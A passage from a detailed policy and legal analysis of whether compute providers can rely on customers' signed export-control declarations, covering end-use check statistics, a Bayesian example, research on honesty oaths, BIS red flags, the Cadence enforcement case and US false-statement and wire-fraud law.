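| East Asia and the Pacific | 37% | 36.2% | 23% |
| Western Hemisphere | 10% | 14.3% | 17% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 7% | 40% | 10% |
| North Africa and the Middle East | 5% | 55.3% | 33% |
| South and Central Asia | 4% | 16.7% | 50% |

The rates for the smaller regions are based on too few checks to mean much. The department opened just over 390 checks in 2025, so South and Central Asia's 4% share was about 16 checks, and a handful of cases could move its rate from 17% to 50%.

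The most common reason for an unfavorable result was refusal to cooperate, with 55 cases. Another 29 involved derogatory information or an unreliable foreign party. Officials could not confirm the order or the receipt of the goods in 20 cases, or the existence of the foreign party in nine. In five cases the storage was not secure. These add up to 118, more than 27% of 350 (about 95), so some cases presumably had several causes.

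Poor storage is unrelated to whether anyone lied about the end user. The categories closest to a false declaration are unconfirmed orders or deliveries and parties that officials could not show to exist. Together they account for at most 29 cases, or about 8% of those closed. Some refusals may also have involved lies, but the totals don't show how many.

The State Department counts a refusal to cooperate as unfavorable, whereas BIS would normally call it unverified. Blue Lantern's 27% is therefore best compared with the almost 20% of BIS checks rated either unfavorable or unverified, not with the 6% rated unfavorable. The comparison is still imperfect because the two agencies check different goods and buyers.

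GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) reports that in February 2025 the Defense Department was tracking more than 150 possible violations by foreign partners who had received arms from the US government. The number of transfers officials had examined is unknown, so this count can't be turned into a rate.

### Swiss inspections of delivered arms

A foreign government that buys Swiss war materiel has normally had to sign a declaration that it will not re-export the materiel without Swiss consent. In 2012, Swiss hand grenades exported to the United Arab Emirates in 2003 and 2004 turned up with Syrian rebels. Since November 2012, the State Secretariat for Economic Affairs (SECO) has been able to reserve the right to check on site whether the buyer is keeping its promise.

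SECO's *Le contrôle à l'exportation suisse des armes légères et de petit calibre* explains that the declaration now includes this inspection right for every buyer outside a list of partner countries, even when SECO suspects nothing. The clause is therefore routine, but SECO still has to choose which buyers to visit. It made 65 inspections in 40 countries between 2012 and the end of 2024, according to its *Ausfuhr von Kriegsmaterial im Jahr 2024* (2025). Swissinfo's *Switzerland Today* gives a later total of about 70 in 42 countries. Neither source gives an overall pass rate, and one based on five or six visits a year would be unreliable.

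A failed inspection can be hard to interpret. In Jordan in February 2025, Swiss inspectors could verify only slightly more than a third of the materiel. Swissinfo's *Jordan rebuffs Swiss arms control inspectors* reports that Jordan did not let them inspect certain weapons and that there was "no trace" of some others. The weapons they were not allowed to inspect may have been in a depot the whole time. In an earlier inspection in Lebanon, inspectors could account for only nine of 40 weapons exported in 2016, and Switzerland then stopped arms exports to the country (Swissinfo's *Switzerland halts arms exports to Lebanon due to missing weapons*).

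SECO says inspections seem to be the most effective way to prevent unauthorized transfers, but in a 2018 audit the Swiss Federal Audit Office judged inspections abroad resource-intensive and less effective. It wanted SECO to do more audits of Swiss manufacturers.

The inspections may now become rarer. On November 29, 2026, 54.3% of Swiss voters approved a law under which buyers will not always have to sign the declaration, according to Xinhua's *Swiss voters agree to ease war materiel export rules* (2026). Without a declaration, Switzerland also loses the right to inspect that came with it. A compute provider could similarly write consent to a later audit into its customer's declaration, which would make the signature useful even if the provider did not believe the rest of the form.

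### Why these figures are not a base rate

The base rate is the share of all declarations that are false, including unchecked ones. Officials mostly check shipments that look risky, so the share of false declarations among checked shipments can be far from the base rate.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that buyers divert 1,000 of 100,000 shipments. Officials pick out 2,000 shipments that look suspicious, 400 of which were diverted. If inspectors recognize every diversion, they will report a failure rate of 20%. The rate across all shipments is 1%, and the rate among the 98,000 they didn't check is about 0.6%.

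Changes in the reported rate from year to year are hard to interpret because better targeting would raise it even if diversion did not increase. The fall in Blue Lantern's rate to 27% may mean that buyers behaved better, as the law firm's title suggests, or that officials chose different cases. The unfavorable share of BIS's Russia and Belarus checks rose from 1% to 7% in a year when the number of checks nearly tripled, and this rise could also reflect either buyers' behavior or the choice of cases.

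BIS's checks are not a consistent sample of risky shipments. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General interviewed the eight specialists who chose which shipments to check and found that most did not know about or use the main targeting guidelines, and none carried out a risk assessment. One looked at transactions 12 months old, while another went back as far as five years.

Checks could also understate how often declarations are false. Inspectors need access, which the worst offenders have the most reason to refuse, and BIS notifies the company or its government before a visit, which can give the company time to hide evidence.

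Choosing some checks at random would help show how often shipments are diverted. If 1% of shipments were diverted and inspectors recognized every case, 300 random checks would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. That is about a sixth of the checks BIS made in 2025. Measuring a 1% rate to within half a percentage point would take about 1,500 checks, most of a year's work for BIS, and nearly all of them would find no diversion.

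### What a signature does to a provider's estimate

Without a measured base rate, a provider has to assume one. Suppose, for illustration, that it has 1,000 large customers and 10 of them are diverters.

Before anyone signs a declaration, the chance that a given customer is a diverter is 1%. If all 1,000 customers sign, the chance is still 1%, because the signatures do not help the provider tell diverters from honest customers.

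Now suppose that 30% of diverters and 2% of honest customers decline to sign. Three diverters decline and seven sign. Of the 990 honest customers, about 20 decline (19.8, to be exact) and 970 sign. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that a customer who signed is a diverter:

P(diverter | signs) = P(signs | diverter) × P(diverter) ÷ P(signs)

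= 0.70 × 0.01 ÷ (0.70 × 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.99) = 0.007 ÷ 0.9772 ≈ 0.7%

For a customer who declined, the same rule gives:

P(diverter | declines) = 0.30 × 0.01 ÷ (0.30 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99) = 0.003 ÷ 0.0228 ≈ 13%

A provider learns much more from a refusal to sign than from a signature. Diverters are 15 times as likely as honest customers to decline (30% against 2%), but only somewhat less likely to sign (70% against 98%). Even so, about 87% of those who decline are honest. A provider that turned away everyone who declined would lose about 20 honest customers and three diverters, and would keep the seven diverters who signed.

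The result depends heavily on the two refusal rates:

| Diverters who decline | Honest customers who decline | Chance of a diverter among signers | Chance of a diverter among decliners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1% | No one declines |
| 30% | 2% | 0.7% | 13% |
| 30% | 10% | 0.8% | 2.9% |
| 5% | 2% | 0.97% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 2% | 1.01% | 0.5% |

The third row could describe a form that many honest companies cannot sign, such as BIS's broad 2025 attestation for a provider with lawful Chinese clients. In the last row, diverters sign more readily than honest customers, so a refusal is weak evidence that the customer is honest. This is plausible because an honest company's lawyers may object to wording that a front company has no reason to care about. Diverters who lose a deal by refusing to sign may also learn to sign the next form.

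A higher base rate also raises both estimates. With 50 diverters instead of 10, and the original refusal rates, a signer has a 3.6% chance of being a diverter and a decliner has a 44% chance.

No provider seems to have published how many customers decline to sign a declaration. Blue Lantern's figure of 55 refusals to cooperate, out of more than 350 closed cases, is a poor basis for estimating that number. A dishonest company risks more by letting an inspector in than by signing a form, so it would probably refuse a visit more often.

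Checking the signed statements can do more than collecting them. Suppose the provider tests the customers who signed, and the test flags half of the diverters and 3% of the honest customers. It would flag three or four diverters and about 29 honest customers, so roughly 11% of those flagged would be diverters. The chance that a customer who passed is a diverter would fall from 0.7% to about 0.4%.

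### Does signing make people more honest?

The example assumes that signing doesn't change what a customer does. If signing deterred some would-be diverters, the base rate would fall, even if every customer signed. Psychologists have tested a version of this idea on individuals, but that research has a troubled history.

In *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient*, Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012) claimed that people report more honestly when they sign a form at the top, before filling it in, than when they sign at the bottom. In one laboratory experiment, 101 people solved puzzles for money and reported their own scores. They reported that 37% of those who signed at the top cheated, compared with 79% of those who signed at the bottom and 64% of those who did not sign. In a field experiment with a car insurer, covering 13,488 policies, customers who signed at the top supposedly reported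 driving about 10% more miles than those who signed at the bottom, which would tend to raise their premiums.

In 2020, *Signing at the Beginning Versus at the End Does Not Decrease Dishonesty*, by the original team and two other researchers, reported five experiments similar to the originals, with 4,559 participants in total, and a direct repeat of the puzzle experiment with 1,235. Signing first made no difference to honesty in any of them.

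The researchers also released the insurance data, and in 2021 the blog Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated it. For example, the reported mileages were spread almost evenly between zero and 50,000 and then stopped abruptly, which real driving would not produce. The journal retracted the 2012 paper that year. In 2023 Data Colada reported signs of tampering in the puzzle data too, so the paper should not count as evidence that a signature works.

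But the failed replications mainly compared two places for a signature, and didn't settle whether promising to be honest works better than making no promise. Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2025) tested that in *Effectiveness of Ex Ante Honesty Oaths in Reducing Dishonesty Depends on Content*. They asked 44 researchers to propose and select oaths, then tested 21 of the oaths in an experiment with 21,506 people in Britain and the United States, including one group that took no oath. Participants earned money and then reported their income for tax, so they could keep more by underreporting it.

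Ten of the 21 oaths significantly improved tax compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best one nearly halved evasion. The other 11 had no statistically significant effect, and neither experts nor laypeople could predict which oaths would work best. This is much better evidence than the 2012 paper offered. Wording evidently matters, and a provider can't assume that its own form has the right wording.

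#### From small sums to organized diversion

In these experiments, people were tempted to cheat for a small sum and decided within minutes whether to do it. An oath may have reminded them that they would rather be honest. An organized diverter has usually decided to cheat long before receiving the form, and may have set up a company to fill it in. In the Thailand case, English allegedly signed two certifications for different buyers within about six months.

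The signer may also not be the person lying. If a concealed client has told an employee of the front company that the model is for a hospital, the employee can swear to that sincerely and the declaration will still be false. If the signer knows the truth, colleagues, superiors and a large payment all encourage them to lie. None of the experiments reproduced those pressures, so they give little reason to expect that an oath would make even one of the ten diverters tell the truth.

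The findings may carry over better to ordinary customers. An engineer might understate the size of a training run to avoid questions, or a sales manager might leave out a minority shareholder because tracing the ownership is tedious. These misstatements and omissions are closer to the small temptations in the tax experiment, and a well-worded oath could plausibly reduce them.

A provider could test whether an oath makes declarations more accurate by randomly giving customers a form with or without one, then comparing each job's declared size with the bill. A trial with 1,000 customers might show whether the oath makes honest companies more careful. It would show almost nothing about diverters, because each group would contain only about five of them and the provider would not know which customers they were.

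## When a provider may rely on a customer's declaration

A customer's signed declaration is weak evidence that the customer is telling the truth, but it can change the provider's legal position, because many US export rules apply only when a supplier has "knowledge" of a forbidden user or use.

If a tenant hides its Shanghai parent company and rents 1,000 H100s, whether the provider broke the November 2026 rule depends largely on what the provider knew. A plausible signed declaration from the tenant helps show that the provider did not know about the parent company.

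### What counts as knowledge

Under the EAR, knowing something includes being aware that it is highly probable, as well as being certain of it. BIS can infer that awareness from evidence that a person consciously disregarded facts they knew or willfully avoided learning others. A provider that suspects a tenant is a front company and avoids opening an email that would confirm it may therefore count as knowing.

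Carelessness is harder to fit into this definition. In 2004 BIS proposed adding a "reasonable person" standard and replacing the words "high probability", but the current definition contains neither change. A provider that honestly missed a warning is therefore in a better position than one that saw it and carried on. In practice the two cases can be hard to tell apart, especially because the definition also covers "reason to know".

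The Export Law Blog has pointed out that it is also unclear when an employee's knowledge counts as the company's. BIS tells exporters in its guidance that an employee's knowledge "can be imputed to a firm". If a support engineer learns a tenant's real name during a call, the provider could be liable even if the compliance officer who holds the tenant's form never hears about it.

### Taking the customer's word

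Under BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance, if there are no red flags and the EAR do not expressly require more, a supplier has no duty to verify or "go behind" a customer's statement and can repeat the customer's answers in its own export documents.

Once a red flag appears, the supplier has to inquire about the end use, end user or destination, and then review all the information again. If the answers explain the red flag, the sale can go ahead. Otherwise the supplier should drop the deal or submit the facts to BIS, for example in a license application. A supplier that proceeds with the red flag unexplained risks being found to have had "knowledge" of a violation.

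Suppliers also may not "self-blind". BIS gives the example of a company that instructs its sales staff to tell customers not to discuss the real end use. Avoiding unwelcome information does not protect the company, and BIS would usually treat it as a reason for a harsher penalty.

Relying on this guidance is less safe than it may sound, because BIS says that the guidance does not change or interpret the EAR. The exception for express requirements may also matter more now that the November rule calls for due diligence on customers. A provider with a large order probably has to do more than file the form and wait for a red flag.

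### Red flags for data centers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed 11 further red flags in May 2025. It wrote them for companies that supply advanced chips, including to data centers, but several have an equivalent when a data center rents those chips to a tenant. The right-hand column gives illustrative equivalents, which are not BIS guidance.

| BIS's red flag for a chip supplier | What a provider might notice about a tenant |
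|---|---|
| The customer has little or no online presence, or the English and other versions of its website differ in worrying ways | The English site describes a software startup and the Chinese site describes a purchasing agent |
| The supplier can't establish where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters | The tenant names a holding company but not who owns it |
| The data center can't confirm that it has the power, cooling or space to run the chips | The tenant has no engineers who could run the job |
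| An IaaS provider can't confirm that its users are not headquartered in China | A reseller refuses to say who its clients are |

The last of these red flags is broader than the attestation BIS recommended in the same document, because it also covers inference. A chip supplier would have to ask about a provider's Chinese inference customers, even though serving them might be lawful.

BIS also advises suppliers to check when a new customer was incorporated, and gives incorporation after October 2022, when the chip controls began, as an example of a warning sign. A later date is weak evidence on its own, because many honest AI companies are newer than that, but it means more in combination with other facts. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* describes ALX Solutions, a California company formed 20 days after BIS began requiring licenses for the chips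 the company sold. In August 2025, prosecutors charged two people with using it to send chips to China. They allege that it sold to companies with no apparent history of using such goods and took payments from parties that were not receiving the goods.

Only one of the 29 red flags in BIS's older, general list involves asking about the finished model. If a provider helps train a model with export-controlled weights for a customer headquartered outside a group of favored countries, it should ask whether the customer intends to export the model. Those controls came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS has said it will not enforce, so this red flag probably has little practical effect now.

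### A new tenant with a large training run

Suppose a company registered in Singapore four months ago asks to rent 2,000 H100s from a provider in Malaysia for 60 days. It certifies that neither it nor any parent is headquartered in a D:5 country, and that it will train a shopping assistant with 45 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The order comes to 31.6 million TPP, well above the November threshold, so the headquarters declaration matters.

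The technical figures are consistent, since the declared job needs about 4.05 × 10^24 FLOP and the booking would deliver about 4.1 × 10^24 at 40% utilization. If the provider knew nothing else, the form would look better than most.

But the provider looks the company up and finds two directors, no customers and nobody who has ever worked in AI. "Little or no business background" is on BIS's general list, and the order does not fit the company. The signed form can't settle these doubts, because it comes from the same company. The provider has to ask who will run the job, who will own the model and who is paying the bill, about $5.8 million at $2 per chip-hour.

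The tenant might reply that it is a new subsidiary of a Korean retailer and that the retailer's engineers will do the work. The provider can check this with the retailer, using contact details it found independently. If the retailer confirms the story and its accounts show that it can pay, the provider can reasonably rely on the certification again.

Or the tenant might say that contractors will do the work, decline to name them, and make its first payment through a trading company in Hong Kong. A second signature would add almost no assurance. If the provider goes ahead and the real user turns out to be a developer in Shenzhen, the provider's file will contain both the tenant's denial and the reasons not to believe it. If the real user turns out to be Singaporean, the provider has not broken the November rule, however badly it handled the warning.

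### How banks rely on a customer's certification

US banks follow a similar rule when a company opens an account, and it is more explicit about what they may take on trust. The rule, *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers*, comes from the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) and appears in the eCFR, the online version of the federal regulations. The company must name every individual who owns 25% or more of it, plus one person who runs it. Whoever opens the account certifies the answers to the best of their knowledge.

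The bank must then verify the identity of each person named. It may rely on the customer's statement that those people are the owners, unless it knows of facts that "would reasonably call into question" that statement.

If a company names Ms. Lim as its sole owner, for example, the bank might use a copy of her passport to check that she is a real person. It does not have to check that she owns the company, and FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026) confirms that a bank need not independently investigate a customer's ownership structure. The customer must not name a nominee, someone who holds shares on another person's behalf, but FinCEN makes the customer responsible for following this rule. A front company could therefore pass the bank's checks by naming a nominee with a real passport, at least until something looked wrong.

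Banks used to have to identify and verify a company's beneficial owners every time it opened an account. FinCEN relaxed this rule in February 2026. Under its *Exceptive Relief from Requirement to Identify and Verify Beneficial Owners* (2026), banks need to do this only when the company opens its first account, when they learn facts that cast doubt on the earlier answers, or when their own risk procedures call for it. In the last case, the customer can confirm, even verbally, that the earlier information is still correct, and the bank keeps a record of the confirmation.

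On November 17, 2026, FinCEN proposed writing this relief into the rule itself, with comments due by January 19, 2027. The law firm WilmerHale welcomes the relief in *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) because it sees little value in collecting the same information repeatedly. The relief makes sense for a company that opens five accounts in a week. It would suit compute rental less well, since a new booking may be for a different client and a different model even if the tenant's owners have not changed.

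Banks have a firmer right than exporters to rely on what a customer declares, because the banks' right is set out in regulation rather than guidance. Banks also have duties that compute providers generally lack. They must monitor accounts, report suspicious activity, understand the nature and purpose of the customer relationship, and keep ownership information for five years after the account closes. A compute rule that let providers rely on a customer's certification without requiring monitoring would omit much of what makes this reliance tolerable in banking.

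The bank rule also does not excuse a bank that ignores what it has learned about exports. MassPoint PLLC, a law firm, reads BIS's separate guidance to banks as barring them from relying on a customer's claim of export compliance when they have reason to know it is false.

### What Cadence's staff knew

Cadence Design Systems, a California company, sells software and hardware for designing computer chips. From 2015 to 2020, its Chinese subsidiary supplied about $45.3 million of these products to a customer called Central South CAD Center (CSCC). According to BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems*, issued in July 2025, CSCC was an alias for China's National University of Defense Technology, which had been on the Entity List since February 2015.

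The customer database listed CSCC under its own name as a company at 54 Beiya Road in Changsha. That address does not exist, but 54 Deya Road is on the university's campus.

Several groups of employees had seen that CSCC was the university under another name. A few months after the listing, one of them warned colleagues by email to be careful to call the customer CSCC, because "the subject [was] too sensitive". Sales staff prepared training invitations addressed to CSCC's people at the university. Engineers supervised an installation at the university's north gate, and a technician described one site as a "military based campus".

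Managers had warnings too. A vice president for the Asia Pacific region told colleagues that CSCC designed the TianHe supercomputers, which had put the university on the Entity List. In April 2020 a credit manager reported that there was "literally nothing" about CSCC in English and that a colleague had found nothing in Chinese. Cadence's finance staff treated this lack of information as a credit risk. The subsidiary later exported another $15.6 million worth of products to CSCC.

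In January 2019, Cadence asked CSCC for a Letter of Assurance confirming that no prohibited end user or end use was involved. BIS's order does not give CSCC's reply. Sales continued for more than a year and a half, until Cadence's US legal team found the red flags during a more thorough review in September 2020 and stopped exports to CSCC.

Cadence then agreed to transfer CSCC's contracts to Phytium, a chip designer that one employee called "the same customer". In January 2021, a manager noted that the audit process required separate documents for the two companies, and sent both letters in a single email to one person.

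BIS imposed a civil penalty of $95,312,000 and required two audits of Cadence's export compliance. Cadence also agreed to plead guilty in a criminal case, and the Department of Justice put the total payment at more than $140 million, about three times the value of the exports to CSCC.

Three of BIS's 61 charges against Cadence did not depend on what the company knew. Huawei and two other listed companies had downloaded Cadence's software because of gaps in Cadence's systems, and BIS charged this as prohibited conduct. A customer's declaration is of limited use against such a charge.

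The law firm Hughes Hubbard sees the Cadence case as BIS's response to members of Congress who complained in 2024 that the agency was not using the full definition of knowledge. Cadence admitted to "reason to know", including awareness of a high probability. But its employees had been writing the university's name in emails and letters for years, so the case is weak evidence of how BIS would treat a supplier with only a few ambiguous hints.

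### Whether a declaration shields the provider

Critics can argue that declarations let providers stop checking their customers. BIS's guidance partly supports this view, since a supplier that has a signed form and sees no red flags generally has no duty to verify the form. A provider has a commercial reason not to check further, and it can limit what it learns, for example by keeping few login records. BIS forbids suppliers to self-blind by cutting off information that reaches them "in the normal course of business". But a provider that never collected login records could argue that it had cut nothing off, and the guidance doesn't settle whether failing to collect them counts as self-blinding.

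Defenders of declarations can reply that a specific declaration makes it harder for a provider to claim ignorance. If a customer declared inference but the provider's usage records show two months of training, an employee who sees both has found a red flag, and the provider may be liable if it does nothing.

The enforcement record supports part of each argument. Cadence's request for a letter did not protect it, because its own staff already had much better information than the letter could have given them. This suggests that paperwork does not protect a supplier that already knows the truth. It doesn't show what happens to a supplier that asks for a form, learns nothing more and is deceived. Such a supplier may never be charged, and then its case would not appear in the record. Super Micro is perhaps the nearest example, since prosecutors say insiders deceived its compliance team and the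 March 2026 indictment did not charge the company.

The Thailand case partly supports the defenders, because both orders were on behalf of a named Thai company, which gave the seller and the chip maker something specific to check. But it shows only that a specific claim helps a supplier willing to check it. No published action appears to have penalized a compute provider for ignoring usage that contradicted a tenant's declaration, so the claim that specificity raises a provider's exposure is a reasonable but untested reading of the rules.

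Even a declaration that gave a provider a good legal defense would not protect it from every consequence. BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List without saying that it had diverted any chips, and Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace* (2025) points out that BIS may list foreign parties for supporting certain AI training even if they lacked knowledge. For a provider in Malaysia that depends on American chips, a listing could be worse than a fine, and signed customer declarations might not prevent it.

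If the defenders are right about exposure, however, a cautious provider has a reason to ask for vague answers, since it can't be blamed for missing a contradiction that its form kept from appearing. The existing red flags partly discourage this. A customer's reluctance to discuss its end use is the first item on BIS's general list, and Morrison Foerster advises closer scrutiny of customers who cannot explain what they will do with the chips. But a customer who readily answers "AI research" is not reluctant, and a provider that designed its form to accept that answer is unlikely to question it. To prevent this, BIS would have to specify what a declaration must contain and require someone to compare it with the bill.

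## Which laws punish a false declaration

No federal statute specifically covers lies told to a compute provider. Prosecutors have to use general laws on false statements, export controls and fraud, and their choice depends first on who was lied to. A tenant that deliberately lies to BIS in a license application has probably committed a federal crime, but it may not have broken any US law if it tells the same lie to a data center in Malaysia that just keeps the form on file.

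| Law | Who has to hear the lie | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| False statements, 18 U.S.C. 1001 | Anyone, if the matter is within a federal body's jurisdiction | 5 years |
| Export Control Reform Act | BIS or another US agency, directly or through someone else | 20 years |
| Wire fraud, 18 U.S.C. 1343 | Anyone, if the lie is meant to obtain money or property | 20 years |
| Smuggling, 18 U.S.C. 554 | No one, because the offense concerns goods | 10 years |

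### Lies to the government

Under section 1001, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly and willfully made a false statement, that it was material, and that it concerned a matter within the jurisdiction of a federal body. A statement is material if it could influence the decision it was made to affect, even if it didn't. The statement does not have to be under oath. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or eight in terrorism cases. The maximum fine is usually $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for a company.

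The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, has a false-statement offense of its own with much higher penalties. According to the U.S. Code's *§ 4819. Penalties*, nobody may make a "false or misleading representation, statement, or certification" to the Commerce Department or another US agency in any of three settings:

- an investigation or other action subject to the EAR
- the preparation or use of an export control document, such as a license application, or of a required report
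- an export, re-export or transfer within a country, or certain services by US persons

Anyone who does so willfully faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Section 764.2(g) of the EAR (BIS, *Part 764*) repeats the prohibition almost word for word.

Both versions cover false and misleading statements, including those made "indirectly through any other person". This matters for compute because a tenant rarely deals with BIS directly. Under the January 2026 rule on H200-class chips, for example, a Chinese cloud company may ask its clients who their owners are and pass the answers to an American exporter, which submits them to BIS. A client that hides its parent company has then made a false or misleading statement to BIS through those two companies.

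BIS can also charge someone with causing another person's violation. BIS's *Manoj Bhayana, Respondent; Final Decision and Order* (2011) concerned a certificate containing false and misleading information. For its first charge, the agency relied on section 764.2(b), which covers people who cause, aid or abet a violation, instead of accusing Bhayana of making a false statement.

#### Civil penalties

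BIS can impose civil penalties without a criminal trial. The misrepresentation clause does not mention knowledge or intent, so a company that carelessly passed on a false answer could in principle have to pay.

Congress set the maximum civil penalty at $300,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Baker McKenzie's *Annual Increase in Civil Monetary Penalties for OFAC, State, Commerce and DOE* reports that inflation adjustments had raised the fixed amount to $374,474 by January 2025. That figure still applies because the Office of Management and Budget canceled the 2026 adjustment in April of that year. *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* (Vought, 2026) explains that a government shutdown had prevented the collection of the necessary price data. Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for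 2026* (2026) confirms that the cancellation applies to export control penalties.

For any transaction worth more than about $187,000, twice the value exceeds the fixed amount and so sets the maximum penalty. The statute does not say how to value a rental. The new Singapore company wanted 2,000 H100s for 60 days, which would cost about $5.8 million. If the rental is the transaction, the maximum is about $11.5 million per violation. BIS might argue instead that the transaction is the transfer of the chips. At an illustrative price of $25,000 each, the chips would be worth $50 million, which would raise the maximum to $100 million.

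A fine is hard to collect from a shell company in another country, but the US Bureau of Industry and Security can also issue a denial order, which can restrict a named person's access to items subject to the Export Administration Regulations. A provider that depends on American chips would have a strong reason to obey the order, even if the tenant ignored it.

The choice of charge also affects whether the Commerce Department can bar a convicted person from exporting for up to ten years. It can do so after a conviction under the export statute or for smuggling or federal conspiracy, but the U.S. Code does not list section 1001 or wire fraud among the offenses that allow this.

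### Lies that go no further than the provider

Section 1001 can apply to a statement made to a private company. In *United States v. Yermian* (1984), an employee of a defense contractor lied about his criminal record and past jobs on a security questionnaire, which his employer sent to the Defense Department. Yermian said he had not known the form would go to the government, but the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that prosecutors did not have to prove that he knew.

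The questionnaire was a Defense Department form, and the department planned to use the answers. A form that a provider writes to protect itself has a much weaker connection to any federal decision. BIS's recommended certification from May 2025 falls in between, because the agency suggested the questions but does not routinely receive the answers. Prosecutors could argue that the form concerns chips BIS regulates. The defense could answer that the agency gave voluntary advice and had no decision to make about the rental.

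The connection is stronger if the provider submits the form with a license application or gives it to an inspector. Under 18 U.S.C. 2, a person who willfully causes someone innocent to commit the act that makes up an offense is as guilty as if they had done it. A tenant could therefore be responsible for a false statement that an honest provider repeats to BIS.

The rules are clearer for arms exports than for commercial AI chips. Section 127.2 of the Code of Federal Regulations treats any false statement in an export or temporary import control document as made within federal jurisdiction for the purposes of section 1001. Section 764.2 of the EAR, which covers commercial AI chips, has no equivalent sentence.

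In section 764.2(g), "indirectly through any other person" more naturally refers to a statement that reaches an agency through someone else than to a lie told to anyone in connection with an export, because the alternative in the same sentence is a statement made "directly to BIS" or another agency. On that reading, a false form that stays in the provider's files would not violate the section. No published decision seems to have settled this for a rental.

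If two or more people planned the lie, prosecutors could also consider conspiracy to defraud the United States, one of the charges to which Sun pleaded guilty in the Super Micro case. This charge covers agreements to obstruct a federal agency's work by deceit, even if nobody loses property. But prosecutors would need evidence that the planners meant to interfere with BIS, not just to deceive the provider.

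#### Wire fraud

Wire fraud is the most obvious charge when a customer lies only to the provider and not to the government. Prosecutors must prove a scheme to obtain money or property through material falsehoods, an intent to defraud, and the use of interstate or international electronic communications. An online order placed with an American provider would usually meet the last requirement. It is less clear whether a customer that pays its bill has obtained property by deceit.

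In *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a theory of wire fraud that might have covered false declarations. Louis Ciminelli, a contractor, had helped shape the bidding terms for a $750 million development in Buffalo to favor his own company. Prosecutors argued that this deprived the body awarding the contract of valuable economic information it needed to make its decision. The Court unanimously held that a right to such information is not a traditional property interest, so depriving someone of it is not wire fraud. The same objection would apply to a provider's interest in knowing who its tenant really is.

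Prosecutors have a better argument under *Kousisis v. United States* (2025). A painting contractor won two public contracts in Philadelphia after promising to obtain supplies from a disadvantaged business. That business supplied nothing and only passed along paperwork and payments. The contractor did the painting and argued that Pennsylvania had received the work it paid for. The Court upheld the convictions, holding that a person who uses a material lie to obtain money or property can be guilty of fraud even without intending to cause a financial loss.

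Under *Kousisis*, paying the full price for compute is not a complete defense to a fraud charge. But the contractor in that case received money, whereas a tenant receives the use of chips, and prosecutors still have to show that this use is property.

There is a good argument that rented compute is property under the fraud statutes when the tenant reserves whole machines. A provider that gives one tenant 2,000 chips for 60 days cannot rent them to anyone else during that time, as with a leased crane. Property also does not have to be physical. In *Carpenter v. United States* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a newspaper's confidential business information was property under the fraud statutes.

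The defense could reply that the provider sold a service and never gave up ownership or physical control of the chips. In 1977 the Supreme Court of Virginia overturned a graduate student's larceny convictions for unauthorized use of a university computer, partly because the state's larceny laws did not cover computer time. The legislature changed the law the following year. The service argument is stronger for a customer that sends questions to a shared model than for one that has exclusive use of a cluster.

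In 2024 prosecutors brought a wire fraud case against Charles Parks of Nebraska over cloud compute. Parks used shell companies and false statements to obtain more than $3.5 million of computing from two providers, mined cryptocurrency with it and did not pay. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud, so no court had to decide whether compute is property. The unpaid bills also make the case easier than one against a tenant that pays on time.

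Reserved compute probably qualifies as property, given *Kousisis* and the provider's loss of the right to use its own machines. This is less certain for shared services, and an appeals court may yet disagree. Prosecutors could not avoid the property question by relying on a false license application to BIS, because the Supreme Court held in *Cleveland v. United States* (2000) that a license the government has not yet issued is not property in the government's hands.

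Location may be the larger obstacle. A Singapore company that lies to a Malaysian provider may do nothing in the United States, and federal courts have generally applied the wire fraud statute to a foreign scheme only when it involved substantial use of the wires in the United States. The export statute reaches further abroad because American chips usually remain subject to the EAR after they leave the country.

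### True, misleading and insincere statements

All of these laws are harder to use if the declaration was literally true. Patrick Thompson borrowed $219,000 from a Chicago bank in three loans. After the bank failed, a company collecting for the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation billed him about $269,000, including interest. Thompson disputed the amount and said he had borrowed $110,000, which was the size of the first loan.

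In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a statute prohibiting "false" statements meant to influence the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, among others, does not cover statements that are misleading but true. The Court sent the case back for a lower court to consider whether Thompson's statements were false in context.

A tenant charged under section 1001 would probably cite *Thompson*, because the section's main false-statement clause also lacks the word "misleading". But *Thompson* did not interpret section 1001, which also covers fraudulent statements and some forms of concealment. The tenant could not use the decision in the same way against a charge under section 764.2(g), which does contain "misleading". Wire fraud can also cover some half-truths.

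Three possible answers on a rental form give a prosecutor very different amounts to work with:

| Wording | What it claims | What would make it false | Value for a charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "For AI research" | A broad purpose | Work that is not AI research in any ordinary sense | Very low |
| "No parent company is headquartered in a D:5 country" | A present fact | A parent company in Shanghai on the date of signing | High |
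| "We will not serve military users" | A promise | An intention, when signing, to serve them | Low without evidence of intent |

#### "For AI research"

Most people would say that a company training a surveillance model for an army is doing AI research. If the company declares its purpose as "AI research", it leaves out the customer and the model's purpose, but it does not deny that the customer is an army. After *Thompson*, a prosecutor would have little chance of convicting the company under a law that covers only false statements.

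The question on the form can change this. If the provider asks "Who will own the finished model?" and the tenant writes "AI research", the answer is evasive but makes no claim about ownership. "Our own AI research" would imply that no client is involved. That could be misleading under section 764.2(g) if it reached BIS, and it could be false if the tenant had already agreed to hand over the model.

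#### "No parent company is headquartered in a D:5 country"

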